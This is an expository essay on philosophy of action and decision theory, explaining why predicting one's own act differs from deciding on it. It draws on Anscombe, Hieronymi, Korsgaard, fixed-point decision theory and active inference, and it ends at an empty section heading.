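# Why predicting your own action is not the same as deciding on it

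## Predicting, deciding and adopting a policy

A prediction about your own action is a belief about what you will do, while a decision settles what to do. People easily confuse the two because someone who has decided to take a job usually also expects to take it, and "I'm going to take it" can express either the decision or the expectation. Philosophers of action, who study what makes behaviour intentional, have worked on the difference since the 1950s. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, encounter it when they ask whether a person may assign probabilities to her own choice. Psychologists and designers of artificial agents face versions of the problem too. An agent, here, is any person or program that chooses among acts.

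### Losing a match and throwing it

You might predict that you will lose a match, or you might decide to throw it (Hieronymi 2026, *Prediction and Decision*). Either way, you expect to lose.

The difference lies in how you got there. If you predicted the loss, you looked at evidence: your opponent has beaten you four times and your knee is bad. A spectator with the same facts could reach the same belief. If you decided to throw the match, you looked at what losing would do for you. Perhaps a gambler has offered you money. Four earlier defeats are not, on their own, a point in favour of losing a fifth time, and a bribe does nothing for your opponent's backhand. (A spectator who hears about the bribe may well bet against you, but only because he expects you to be moved by it.)

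Hieronymi, a philosopher at UCLA, describes predicting and deciding as answers to different questions. Settling whether you will lose a match gives you an ordinary belief that happens to be about yourself, while settling whether to lose it gives you an intention. Anyone can ask the first question about you, but only you can settle the second, even if your coach forecasts the result and advises you to throw the match.

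The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) separates expressions of intention from predictions, or "estimates of the future", by the kind of justification the speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with a student who says "I am going to fail this exam." The student is making a prediction if he adds that he has failed all the others, but expressing an intention if he adds that he wants to annoy his parents. Speaks also notes an awkward case in which the student replies that he always does what he wants, which is evidence that he will fail only if he already intends to.

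Intending to lose also affects how you act and reason in ways that believing you will lose does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes Michael Bratman's influential account, on which an intention controls conduct, tends to stay in place without constant reconsideration, and leads to further reasoning about how to carry it out. Suppose you intend to lose and believe you can only do so by serving double faults in the third set. You are then under rational pressure either to intend the double faults or to drop the plan. A player who merely expects to lose because of double faults is under no such pressure, and can go on practising her serve.

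A person can predict an action without intending to do it, and the reverse may also be possible. Someone can intend to post the bills on the way to work but not believe that he will, because he knows how forgetful he is. Some philosophers dispute this description and say that he intends only to try.

Predictions can still inform decisions. You might throw the match because you predict that you would lose it anyway and want to save your strength. The prediction is then one of the facts you reason from, but you still need a reason to throw the match. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, think it is hard for anyone who deliberates to use evidence about what will happen without reducing the decision to an estimate of what one is going to do.

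Forecasts and decisions also go wrong in different ways. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might be identical word for word. If the shopper's list says "butter" but he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he corrects it by going back for butter. It would be absurd for him to change the word on his list to "margarine" instead. But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he should change the word. If the man's wife wrote the shopping list, it is an order rather than an intention, but it still sets the same sort of standard for what he buys.

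The detective records the shopper's purchases as they happen. A prediction is much the same record, made early. After following the shopper for months, the detective might be able to write out the day's purchases at breakfast. If he writes "butter" and the shopper comes home with margarine, the mistake is still the detective's. The shopper may also cross butter off his own list when he sees the price, but he does so because he has found a reason not to buy it, not because he has discovered that his list was inaccurate.

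Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) uses it to explain the example, in which the detective corrects his list while the shopper corrects what is in his basket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* objects that readers since John Searle in 1975 have used the passage to support a thesis about beliefs and desires that Anscombe does not state there. It reads her as describing two ways of knowing what happens, by believing something already true and by intentionally doing it. To tell a forecast from a decision, it is enough to know whether the mistake is in the list or in the basket when they don't match.

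### Credence, expected utility and policy

Most forecasts involve a degree of belief, or credence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of losing has a credence of 0.8 in losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lays out the standard view that credences in a set of possibilities should add up to 1 when exactly one of the possibilities must be true. When new evidence rules out a possibility, its credence drops to 0 and the others grow in proportion until they add up to 1 again.

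Suppose you are playing a best-of-three-sets match. Your credence is 0.5 that you will lose in two sets, 0.3 that you will lose in three, and 0.2 that you will win, so your credence in losing is 0.8. Then you win a set. You can no longer lose in two, so your credence in losing in three doubles to 0.6 and your credence in winning doubles to 0.4. Your credence in losing has therefore fallen to 0.6. The calculation does not depend on whether you want to lose.

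A forecast of one's own conduct has the same form, with a probability for each act given the evidence:

P(A | E), for each available act A and evidence E.

To get from probabilities to a choice, decision theorists add utilities. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how much the agent prefers it to the alternatives. The preferences need not be selfish, since a person may prefer giving money away to spending it on dinner. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

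EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The decision rule is then to choose the act with the highest expected utility, or any one of the highest if several are tied.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through a small case. You are going for a long walk, the chance of rain is 0.6, and you can take an umbrella or leave it at home. Carrying the umbrella keeps you dry but is a nuisance, and has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. If you leave it, you get 0 in the rain and 10 if the day stays dry. So:

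EU(take) = 5

EU(leave) = (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4

Taking the umbrella is the better choice. Now suppose the chance of rain and your ranking of the outcomes stay the same, but the utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without an umbrella. Taking it is worth 4 and leaving it is worth (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, so leaving it at home is now better. The choice reverses because of a change in how much you mind getting wet compared with carrying the umbrella, which a better weather forecast could not have revealed.

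A forecast of the act itself is even further from a choice. Suppose your flatmate has watched you leave the house on a hundred grey mornings, ninety of them without your umbrella, and so puts the probability that you will leave it behind today at 0.9. With the original utilities, taking it is the better act. These results are compatible, because your flatmate can be right about what you will do even if it is a mistake.

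It also would not help to enter her 0.9 into the calculation as a point in favour of leaving. An act does not become more worth doing merely because the agent is more likely to do it. This is true even in Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, which defines P_A(o) by a ratio with the probability of the act in the denominator. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object that someone deliberating about an act should not assign it a probability at all.

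The rule so far covers a single walk. A policy covers every situation the agent may face. Formally it is a function, often written π, from situations to acts:

π(s) = A,

and what makes it the agent's policy is that the agent acts on it. The umbrella rule generates one. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p) on the original utilities, and taking it is worth 5. So the policy is to take the umbrella when p is above one half and leave it when p is below. (On the revised utilities the threshold rises to two thirds, which is why a 60% chance of rain was no longer enough.) An agent might store its policy as a simple table or work out each entry by a long search when the situation arises.

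Some policies assign a probability to each act instead of picking one. Written down, such a policy can look the same as a forecast, since both list probabilities that add up to 1. But a policy is used to choose an act, while a forecast is used to predict one, much as a shopper's list guides what he buys and a detective's list records it. A policy doesn't have to be a good one. "Never carry an umbrella" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the door to decide whether to take one.

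### The thesis in three parts

The case against letting a forecast stand in for a decision rests on three claims, and each has its critics.

A prediction alone does not produce action. Being sure that you will lose a match does not move your racket. To lose on purpose, you also have to decide to. However, Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing* that an intention just is a belief that one will do something, held on the basis of practical reasoning, so at least some beliefs about one's own future function as intentions. Because such a belief rests on practical reasoning, a spectator could not reach it by studying your results.

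Another claim is that an agent that only fulfils its own predictions has no basis for choosing among them. For example, a player might be so suggestible that she wins whenever she expects to win and loses whenever she expects to lose. Either expectation would turn out to be correct, so she cannot choose between them by asking which is accurate. A critic can fairly reply that people always have desires, and on Wayne Davis's account, to intend an act is to believe that one will perform it because one wants to. The player's desire to win would then give her a reason to expect a win. But she would be choosing by her preference for winning, and an agent that only fulfilled its predictions would not use that preference.

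These two claims are supposed to imply the third, that a decision procedure must select acts by their merits, meaning whatever counts for or against them. In *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, Ratoff (2023) raises the possibility that practical deliberation is a special kind of theoretical calculation, and David Velleman defended a similar view in 1989. If such a view is right, weighing merits differs less from working out what is true than it seems to. The main obstacle, which Donald Davidson pointed out, is that a person's reasons for intending to do something are generally quite different from her reasons for believing that she will, as in the example of the bribe and the bad knee.

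A more modest worry is that the merits of the options don't always settle which one to choose. Buridan's ass stands between two identical bales of hay with no reason to prefer either. Bratman holds that a person in this position can choose, knowing that neither option is best, and Anscombe allows that someone can act intentionally "for no particular reason". The third claim should therefore be a little weaker than it first sounds. Merits have to rule out the worse acts, but they need not single out one act when several are equally good, and tossing a coin is a sensible way to choose among those.

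How to measure merits is a separate question. Expected utility is the prevailing answer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. All four concern how to weigh merits. Someone who rejects expected utility because it gives too little weight to the worst outcome still decides about the umbrella by considering how bad it would be to get wet.

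## A person who knows that a brain implant will make her take a walk

Suppose you are in an experiment and know that an electronic device in your brain is programming everything you do today. It works by determining what you think, not by moving your limbs directly. You get up and decide to spend the morning working, but then it occurs to you that the device must have produced that decision. You rebel and decide to go shopping, but then it occurs to you that the device must have produced that decision too.

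The example comes from *Morality as freedom* (1989) by Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who writes on Kant, and she still defends it in *How We Can Be Free* (2024). She argues that trying to second-guess the implant cannot help you decide what to do and can only stop you from deciding at all. To do anything, you have to ignore the programming and decide "just as if you were free".

Korsgaard's subject knows that the device controls her but not what it will make her do. In a similar case from Hieronymi's *Decision and Prediction* (2026), the subject knows both. Neuroscientists put a chip in her brain and tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She has no need to guess what they will make her do, but she can't simply go along with the plan without deciding to.

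### Why her belief does not get her walking

At five to twelve the walker is still at her desk, sure that she will soon be outside. Her belief does not make her get up. It may lead her to do other things, such as fetching her coat, but only because she wants to be warm on the walk and so decides to fetch it.

The scientists could use the chip to move her legs. Her body would then go around the campus and her prediction would come true, but she would not have taken a walk intentionally. If they want to control her mind and not just her body, they have to make her walk intentionally, which requires making her decide to walk.

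Suppose she works this out and now predicts her decision as well as the walk: "At noon I will decide to go." She still has not decided anything. Her belief that she will decide at noon is much like her belief that she will be hungry by one. The scientists' announcement is excellent evidence that she will walk, but it does not by itself make a walk a good idea. When she does decide, it will be because something seems to her to favour walking, perhaps that the sun is out and she has been sitting all morning.

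Hieronymi concludes that prediction and decision are "stubbornly distinct". The argument is good, but it does not settle every dispute about what a decision is. Marušić and Schwenkler, who hold that an intention is a belief based on practical reasoning, could accept every step and say that the walker has the wrong kind of belief, because hers rests on what the scientists told her. The case does rule out the cruder view that being sure enough that you will do something, on whatever grounds, amounts to deciding to do it.

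One might object that every decision is really a prediction until the act is done. Say that on Monday you decide to go for a long walk on Saturday. You might twist your ankle or change your mind before then, so on Monday you have only some degree of confidence that you will go. Your confidence rises when you buy a train ticket and again when you lace up your boots, but you are certain only once you are walking. On this view, your decision is a prediction like the one made by the woman with the implant, only less certain.

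If you only believe on Monday that you will choose to walk on Saturday, you still have to make that choice on Saturday. But you can also call off a walk that you decided on days ago, so we still need to explain how deciding on Monday differs from believing that you will decide on Saturday.

If you decide on Monday to go walking on Saturday, that settles whether to go. Unless something new comes up, you can get out of bed on Saturday and look for your boots. If your sister, who knows you well, had instead told you on Monday that you would go, and you had believed her without considering whether to go, you would have the same expectation on Saturday. But you would still have to work out whether you wanted to spend the day walking.

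The objection is right that a decision does not guarantee the act. You can have fully decided to take a walk and be only 90% confident that the weather will allow it. But your remaining doubt is about the weather, and thinking more about whether to go would not remove it.

### Whether deciding needs a standpoint of its own

Many philosophers have drawn a larger conclusion from the difference between predicting and deciding. Kant held that a rational being has to act "under the idea of freedom", meaning that it cannot regard its will as determined by something outside itself. He also wanted to leave room for science, which explains events by their causes. According to Hieronymi, he tried to reconcile the two by arguing that scientific methods cannot give us knowledge of the rational will at work.

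Kant's successors often describe this in terms of two standpoints. You take the theoretical standpoint when you explain and predict what people do, including yourself, and the practical standpoint when you decide. You can switch between them, but when you decide you may (or must) ignore what you learned from the theoretical standpoint. This view is attractive partly because it seems to avoid a stranger reading of Kant, on which each of us belongs to two worlds and somehow acts in one from the other.

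The best argument for the view is that nobody can opt out of deciding. If the walker sits back and waits for the implant to take over, she has decided to sit back. Korsgaard argues that we have to act, and that we cannot act while conceiving of ourselves as passive. She grants that we cannot be certain we are active in the required sense, since when we introspect we find only one thought following another. But this doubt can make no real difference to what we do, since someone who has it at breakfast must still choose between working and shopping.

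This is a strong argument that you have to decide what to do, no matter what you believe about the causes of your behaviour, but a much weaker argument for ignoring those beliefs. In the original example, the thought "the device is making me do this" is true whether you work or shop. You lose nothing by ignoring it because it gives you no reason to choose one over the other.

A more specific prediction can be worth considering. Hieronymi points out that the walker might set off early because she believes the scientists will make her walk anyway and she would rather not wait. If she had to set that belief aside to decide, she could not have used it as a reason. Ordinary decisions work the same way. A player deciding whether to take the last shot should consider whether she is likely to choke, and someone choosing a password should consider whether he will forget it. White (2020), in *Self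 Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, makes the related point that, since we are flawed, it seems we should try to anticipate our own bad behaviour and do something about it in advance.

Hieronymi would therefore drop the metaphor of standpoints and keep only her two questions, whether you will act and whether to act. A person can consider both within a minute and use her answer to the first in answering the second.

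A defender of standpoints could still reply that the walker who leaves at half past eleven is using a prediction about noon to decide what to do at half past eleven. Perhaps you can use any prediction in making a decision except a confident prediction of the act you are deciding on.

### Whether she can decide on what she already regards as certain

The decision theorist Isaac Levi summed up the idea as "Deliberation crowds out prediction." If Sam is certain that he will not hand over his wallet, Levi says, then handing it over is not possible from Sam's point of view. And if only one course is possible, Sam seems to have nothing to deliberate about.

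David Hunt objected that this kind of reasoning is fatalistic. The fact that I will do something does not imply that I have no power to do otherwise, so he saw no reason why a rational person who believes the first must also believe the second. Derek Baker responds to this objection in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, and he probably makes the best case that the walker cannot rationally deliberate about whether to take the walk.

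Baker starts by narrowing the claim to cases where your certainty about what you will do comes from something other than your own deliberation, such as a brain scan or an oracle. The claim is that you cannot then rationally deliberate about whether to do it. It does not cover being certain that you will take a job because you have thought it over and decided to. The claim also requires certainty, not just ordinary knowledge. Someone who knows from experience that he never finishes a paper without a deadline can still sensibly think about finishing this one, in case this time is different. The claim applies to the walker because her certainty comes from the scientists.

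He then argues that a perfectly rational agent who knows everything would have to reason like a fatalist. The argument is easier to follow with a perfectly rational walker in place of his agent. Let B stand for her being certain both that she will walk and that, if she walks, it will be because she decides to. Let D stand for her deciding not to walk. The symbol □ means that something holds in every future she now has the power to bring about. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

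B → □B

□(B → ¬D)

Therefore, B → □¬D

The first line holds because she cannot choose to stop being certain. People cannot rationally revise their certainties or simply choose their beliefs. The second holds because a rational person cannot decide against doing something while certain that she will do it. So deciding not to walk is not in her power. Baker adds that if she walks and could not have decided otherwise, the walk was inevitable for her.

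Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, defends a related condition without relying on perfect rationality. For someone to deliberate, her beliefs must leave open how she will decide, but her decision must settle what she will do. Fernandes uses this to explain why we think we are free to choose among several options while we deliberate. The walker's beliefs leave nothing open, so by this standard she cannot deliberate either.

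Hieronymi disagrees. She thinks deciding about an outcome is pointless because the outcome does not depend on your decision, or in her terms is "impervious" to your efforts, not because you are certain of it. Suppose you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of developing into a terminal illness, and nothing you do will change the odds. You are far from certain that you will become ill, but it would still make no sense to try to decide whether to become ill. You can only plan around the risk, perhaps by taking a long trip sooner than you otherwise would. The same attitude is sensible toward your eventual death, which is certain.

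The illness example shows that a decision can be pointless even when the outcome is uncertain, but certainty could still be a second way for a decision to be pointless. To rule this out, Hieronymi needs an outcome that is certain but does depend on your decision. She finds many in what she calls the happy cases, where you predict that you will do what you also think you should. (Predicting that you will do something you think you shouldn't, as procrastinators often can, raises other problems.) For example, you might be certain that you will marry your partner because you know what you care about and what you find convincing. It would be a serious mistake to treat the wedding like your eventual death, which will come whatever you decide. You are certain of the wedding partly because you are certain of your decision, and you still have to make that decision.

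An opponent could object that you are certain about the wedding only because you have, in effect, already made up your mind. Hieronymi concedes that this is often true. Your best friend predicts what you will do by looking at the facts that will persuade you, and if you look at the same facts, you may well be persuaded.

Hieronymi offers a case in which you take the prediction on trust. A friend who has been right about you before tells you that you will adopt a child, and you believe her. "Yes," you say, "I know I will." But adopting a child is a complicated and momentous decision, and you do not yet see the reasons for it in the way your friend expects you to. You are confident that you will adopt, but you have not decided to. If Levi's slogan were right, you would have to suspend your confidence in your friend before you could make up your mind. Hieronymi thinks this is backwards. As you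 slowly came to see the reasons for adopting, you would only become more impressed by how well your friend knows you.

The example of your friend is persuasive, but Baker could reply that your friend might be wrong, so you are very confident rather than certain. Hieronymi has a more fanciful example that is harder to dismiss this way. You hire neuroscientists to help you keep up a habit of morning walks, and you have complete confidence in their methods. One morning you lose your resolve and settle on the sofa. You still believe that the scientists will change your mind, and when the time comes you do decide to go. Anyone who thinks that certainty rules out deciding has to say that you lost your confidence in them, or at least stopped having it in mind, before you got up, but nothing in the example suggests that you did.

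Opponents argue that you can't decide whether to walk if you are already certain what you will do. To decide, they say, you have to consider a future in which you walk and another in which you don't, so you have to regard the future as open, and you can't regard it as both open and certain. Hieronymi answers that you need not seriously consider the second future, just as you can settle whether twice two is four without imagining what it would be like if it were not. She also thinks the argument uses "open" in two senses. The future has to be open in the sense that it depends on what you decide, but you can regard it as open in that sense and still be sure of what you will decide.

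The same distinction limits what Baker can show. His argument implies that the walker cannot decide *against* walking, but it leaves her able to decide in favour. One of his own premises is that an agent who acts intentionally has decided to act. Her walk is therefore not inevitable in the way that her death is, because it will happen only if she decides on it. Baker discusses a similar point from the philosopher Erik Carlson, who notes that you can predict an act on outside evidence and still believe that your deliberation will cause it. Baker replies that it is unclear how deliberation could be rational when you already know how it will end. But a student who has looked up the answer at the back of the book can still work through the problem, and must do so to solve it.

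The walker has one worry that you would not have about the adoption. Your friend is right about you because she knows how you respond to reasons, and she would have predicted something else if the reasons had been different. The scientists will make the walker decide to go even if it is pouring and she has work due at one, so she may well see little point in weighing the rain against the exercise. But her complaint is that the scientists control her decision, and she could make much the same complaint if the chip failed one day in three and she had no idea whether she would walk. Kant himself, in a passage that Baker quotes, objected to the idea of a reason that would "consciously receive direction from any other quarter".

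## An agent that does whatever it predicts it will do

The walker was sure that she would take a walk, but being sure did not make her get up. Suppose we build an agent that carries out every prediction it makes about its own acts. If it expects to stand up, it stands up. Its predictions about itself are never wrong, and it never sits waiting to decide. On David Velleman's theory of intention, people have roughly this kind of link between prediction and action.

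An agent that does whatever it predicts it will do can be talked into harming itself, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on decision theory and artificial intelligence, argued in a comment on a LessWrong post by Anna Salamon. Another commenter, timtyler, had written that an agent comparing its options does not yet know what it will do, because if it knew, it would just do it. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the agent must not yet know which action maximises utility. If it does whichever action it knows it will do, you can tell it "I know you'll shoot yourself", and it will thank you and shoot itself. He called this a short circuit of the type found in Löb's theorem, a result in logic about self-referring proofs.

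Timtyler replied that agents don't have to believe what people tell them. Another reply added that someone who announces what you are about to do is often trying to manipulate you, so you should listen only if you judge the speaker knowledgeable and trustworthy. Timtyler also denied proposing that agents choose this way. He wrote that they do take the actions they predict they will take, but they don't arrive at the prediction by checking that it would come true.

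These are fair points about people, but the agent in the example would still do whatever it predicts. Even if it distrusts strangers and ignores the remark, it has to predict something. If it goes by its own record, it will predict whatever it happened to do last time, and then do it again. The stranger's remark is only one of many things that could have prompted its prediction.

A commenter in the same thread compared the agent to a calculator. We want a calculator that outputs the answer to 2+2, not one that outputs "whatever I output for 2+2". The second calculator would be correct whether it displayed 4 or 900.

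### Why accuracy leaves the act open

Suppose the agent can do A or B. Let p be the probability it predicts for A, and let f(p) be the actual chance that it does A when it predicts p. The prediction is correct when

f(p) = p.

If an agent does A with exactly the probability it predicts, then f(p) = p for every p. Every prediction from 0 to 1 is therefore correct, so the agent cannot choose among them by trying to be accurate.

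Now let A be worth 10 and B worth 0. The expected utility of predicting p is

(p × 10) + ((1 − p) × 0) = 10p.

Predicting A with certainty is worth 10, predicting it with probability 0.3 is worth 3, and ruling it out is worth 0, although all three predictions are equally correct.

You might object that a prediction of 0.3 is a poor one even if the chance really is 0.3, because it leaves so much uncertain. We can take this into account by penalising the agent for the squared gap between p and what happens, counting 1 if it does A and 0 if it does B. Its expected penalty is then

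p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The penalty is largest at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. An agent that wanted the lowest penalty would avoid hedging but would have no reason to prefer certainty of A to certainty of B.

The agent also can't use its preference for A as a basis for predicting A. Its actions depend only on its predictions, so that preference is no evidence that it will do A.

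People sometimes face a milder version of the problem. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short LessWrong post, gives the example of self-confidence. If you think you are competent, you may work at improving and become more so. If you think you are incompetent, you may not bother and get worse, so either belief can turn out true. The post concludes that the real decision is which self-fulfilling belief to adopt, and that you should adopt the most effective one.

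### Choosing the best of the correct predictions

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, turns this idea into a decision rule in *FixDT* (2023). The name, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant, is short for "fixed-point decision theory".

Demski begins with magic that works only if you believe in it, like the wall in the Harry Potter books that you can walk through to the train platform only if you believe you can. Someone who starts with a low credence in getting through will hit the wall, and will have been right to expect it. If an agent has to start from a fixed set of credences, whether it catches the train is a matter of luck.

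An agent using FixDT instead starts from a function that takes any set of credences the agent might hold and returns the probabilities of what would happen if it held them. On most subjects, the output is the same whatever the input. For example, your opinion about tomorrow's rain has no effect on whether it rains. For the magic wall, the probability of getting through is high if the agent's credence in getting through is high, and low if that credence is low.

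The agent then has to satisfy two constraints, which Demski calls epistemic and instrumental. The epistemic constraint is that the agent's credences must be a fixed point, meaning that the function returns the same credences it was given, so they are still correct after their own effects. The instrumental constraint is that the agent must settle on the fixed point with the highest expected utility.

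Some functions have no fixed point. An example comes from the sentence "The agent's credence in this sentence is below one half." If the credence is below one half, the sentence is true and the credence ought to be 1; otherwise the sentence is false and the credence ought to be 0. Demski avoids this problem by requiring the function to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. A continuous function can fall steeply from 1 to 0 around one half, but somewhere on the way down its output must equal its input. He thinks of the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself.

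FixDT also needs a way to turn credences into acts. Demski proposes wiring the agent's motors to its beliefs about them, so that a motor turns on when the agent is confident enough that it will turn on. Once the agent has settled its credences, it has nothing further to decide. It also doesn't need a list of available acts, because an act is any part of the world that responds to the agent's beliefs.

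This solves the problem of the two acts. Every value of p satisfies the epistemic constraint, but the instrumental constraint selects p = 1, which is worth 10. It also keeps the agent that was told it would shoot itself from doing so, provided the agent prefers to live. "I will shoot myself" and "I will not" are both fixed points, and the agent chooses the one it prefers.

But the agent is now comparing what the acts are worth, which forecasting doesn't require. It adopts a belief because of the consequences of holding it, and that is a decision, even if the result is a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler could welcome this conclusion, since the belief rests on practical reasoning. But it doesn't support the idea that an agent could choose an act just by predicting accurately.

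### Whether the agent can learn what it controls

So far the agent has known how the world responds to its predictions. Demski doubts that it could learn this from experience.

Suppose a robot's motor does not simply copy the robot's prediction. If the robot predicts with probability p that the motor will run, the motor runs with probability

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

To find the fixed points, set f(p) equal to p and rearrange:

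p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0.

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. But they behave very differently when the robot is slightly off. Say it predicts 0.6. The motor then runs about 65% of the time, so the robot raises its prediction to 0.648. Now the motor runs about 72% of the time. If the robot keeps correcting itself, its predictions go

0.6 → 0.648 → 0.716 → 0.803 → 0.899 → 0.972 → 0.998

and approach 1. Starting from 0.4, they fall towards 0 in the same way. The slope of f explains why. It is 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 at the midpoint, so each correction makes a small gap from 0.5 about one and a half times as large. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, and small gaps shrink almost to nothing. The two ends attract nearby predictions, while 0.5 repels them.

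An agent that learns from its errors may therefore settle on 0 or 1, but it is unlikely to settle on 0.5, even if it wants 0.5 and a prediction of exactly 0.5 would be correct. Demski points out that the attracting fixed points can be terrible while the repelling ones are wonderful. He imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs help to cause them. Each week there are about 5% more runs than the network forecast, so its honest reporters keep raising their forecasts, and the runs keep increasing. The executives could tell the reporters to lower their forecasts by 10%, but viewers might notice and add the 10% back.

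The agent can miss even an attracting fixed point, because it sees only whether the motor ran, not how the motor would have responded to a different prediction. Suppose it gives equal trust to the true response f and a rival hypothesis g(p) = p/2, under which the response is always half the prediction. Its overall belief is then the average of f and g, and the only fixed point of that average is 0. So the agent predicts that the motor will stay off, and the motor stays off. Because f and g agree at 0, nothing the agent sees will ever count against g.

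With this motor, the agent gets stuck if it gives g more than a fifth of its trust. If it starts with less trust in g, it can settle on a prediction above 0.75. The motor will then run more often than predicted, and the agent will trust g less.

The agent from the beginning of the section, which does whatever it predicts it will do, is no better off. Every prediction is a fixed point for it, and because none of these points attracts or repels, its prediction errors never push it in any direction.

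Demski says these reasons for pessimism are not a proof. A reviewer commenting under *FixDT* is more hopeful. The reviewer describes an agent that watches two switches without knowing which one responds to its predictions and which one behaves like a fair coin. As long as the response has attracting fixed points, the agent gradually learns which switch it controls from the record of what each one did. The reviewer sees little wrong with settling for attracting fixed points.

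Demski also considers a motor that shifts the agent's prediction towards the better act and then acts according to the shifted probability, so that only the best act would be a fixed point. But the motor would then need a way to determine which act is better. He says one might as well build the motor to take the best act outright, which is ordinary decision theory again.

### How the brain might move the body by prediction

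Demski's idea of skewing things towards success comes from active inference, a theory of the brain developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and tries to reduce the error. It can change the prediction, which is perception, or act to change what the senses register.

Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012) argue in *Predictions not commands* that the motor cortex sends predictions of how a movement will feel, rather than commands to the muscles as on the conventional view. In particular, it predicts the signals that will come from stretch receptors in the muscles. The spinal cord compares these predictions with the signals actually arriving. Any mismatch activates motor neurons through the same kind of circuit that produces the knee-jerk reflex, and the muscle contracts until the signals match the prediction. They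 describe such a prediction as "fulfilled", whereas an ordinary perceptual prediction would be corrected.

Adams and colleagues draw some of their evidence from experiments in which researchers stimulated a monkey's motor cortex for half a second. The monkey's arm moved to the same place wherever it started. A fixed set of muscle commands should not do this, since reaching the same place from different positions takes different contractions. They admit that the method is controversial because artificial stimulation can override the cortex's normal activity.

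When you are about to reach for a pencil, your brain predicts the feeling of an outstretched arm, but your senses indicate that your arm is still at your side. If the brain corrected its prediction to match, the arm would not move. According to Wiese (2017), in *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, the brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the arm is not moving, so that the prediction lasts long enough for the reflexes to make it true. The weighting also explains why you can imagine reaching for the pencil without doing so. In that case, the brain gives little weight to the mismatch in the muscles, and the reflexes do not respond.

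If active inference is right, people should be less sensitive to sensations they cause themselves, and they are. When people try to reproduce a force by pressing with their own finger, they press too hard, but they do much better when they control the force through a joystick. An older explanation is that the brain uses a copy of its motor command to predict the sensation, and a well-predicted sensation feels weaker. Wiese prefers active inference, partly because people who are moving also feel the experimenter's touches less strongly, and a copy of their own motor command could not have predicted those touches.

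### Where the preferences come in

None of this explains why you reach for the pencil and not the stapler, because reflexes would fulfil either prediction. Critics of the theory make the same point by asking why, if the brain only acts to avoid prediction error, we don't find a dark room, predict darkness and stay there.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, find two answers in the literature, which they think people have conflated. The older answer is that organisms have optimistic expectations. A hungry animal in the dark room keeps predicting a full stomach despite the evidence. Its prediction error grows, and it can remove the error only by going to eat.

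The newer answer, which Friston and others introduced in 2015, has the agent compare possible courses of action. It gives each one a score called expected free energy:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity.

Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones, and ambiguity measures how uncertain the agent would still be after making its observations. The lower an action's combined score, the more likely the agent is to take it. If the agent prefers to taste coffee, pouring a cup carries less risk than sitting still. If it doesn't prefer any outcome to another, it goes wherever it can learn the most.

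The usual computer models store preferences in a separate table from beliefs about how the world works. Junker and colleagues describe an agent that prefers seeing red but whose surroundings are entirely blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They conclude that the agent has beliefs and something that functions as desire, whatever its designers call it.

Designers of active inference agents often call both an agent's preferences and its predictions beliefs. *Hierarchical Active Inference* equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so a preferred outcome is one the agent expects. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) criticizes the literature for using the letter P for both preferences and predictions, even though the two usually differ.

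An example in *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026), a follow-up to FixDT, brings out what happens if we take this way of speaking literally. A runner thinks she has a 0.36 chance of winning a race if she trains and 0.04 if she doesn't. Her credence that she will train is 0.25, so her credence in winning is

(0.25 × 0.36) + (0.75 × 0.04) = 0.12.

Now she makes winning her goal by raising her credence that she will win to 0.28 and holding it there. To keep her beliefs consistent without changing her odds of winning with or without training, she has to raise her credence that she will train to 0.75. If that credence is self-fulfilling, she is now much more likely to train. But someone who wants to win, and has no reason not to train, should simply train. The 0.75 comes from the arbitrary number she chose for winning. If she had chosen 0.5, no credence in training would have made her beliefs consistent,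 and she would have had to fool herself about the odds.

The post suggests that the runner should not fix the credence. A very slight upward pull on "I will win" would barely change the odds, since she has evidence for those, but could raise "I will train" all the way to 1, because whatever credence she gives it comes true. The post acknowledges that an agent built like this might get stuck in a poor equilibrium, since it cannot jump to the best one as FixDT does.

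### Objections to replacing desires with predictions

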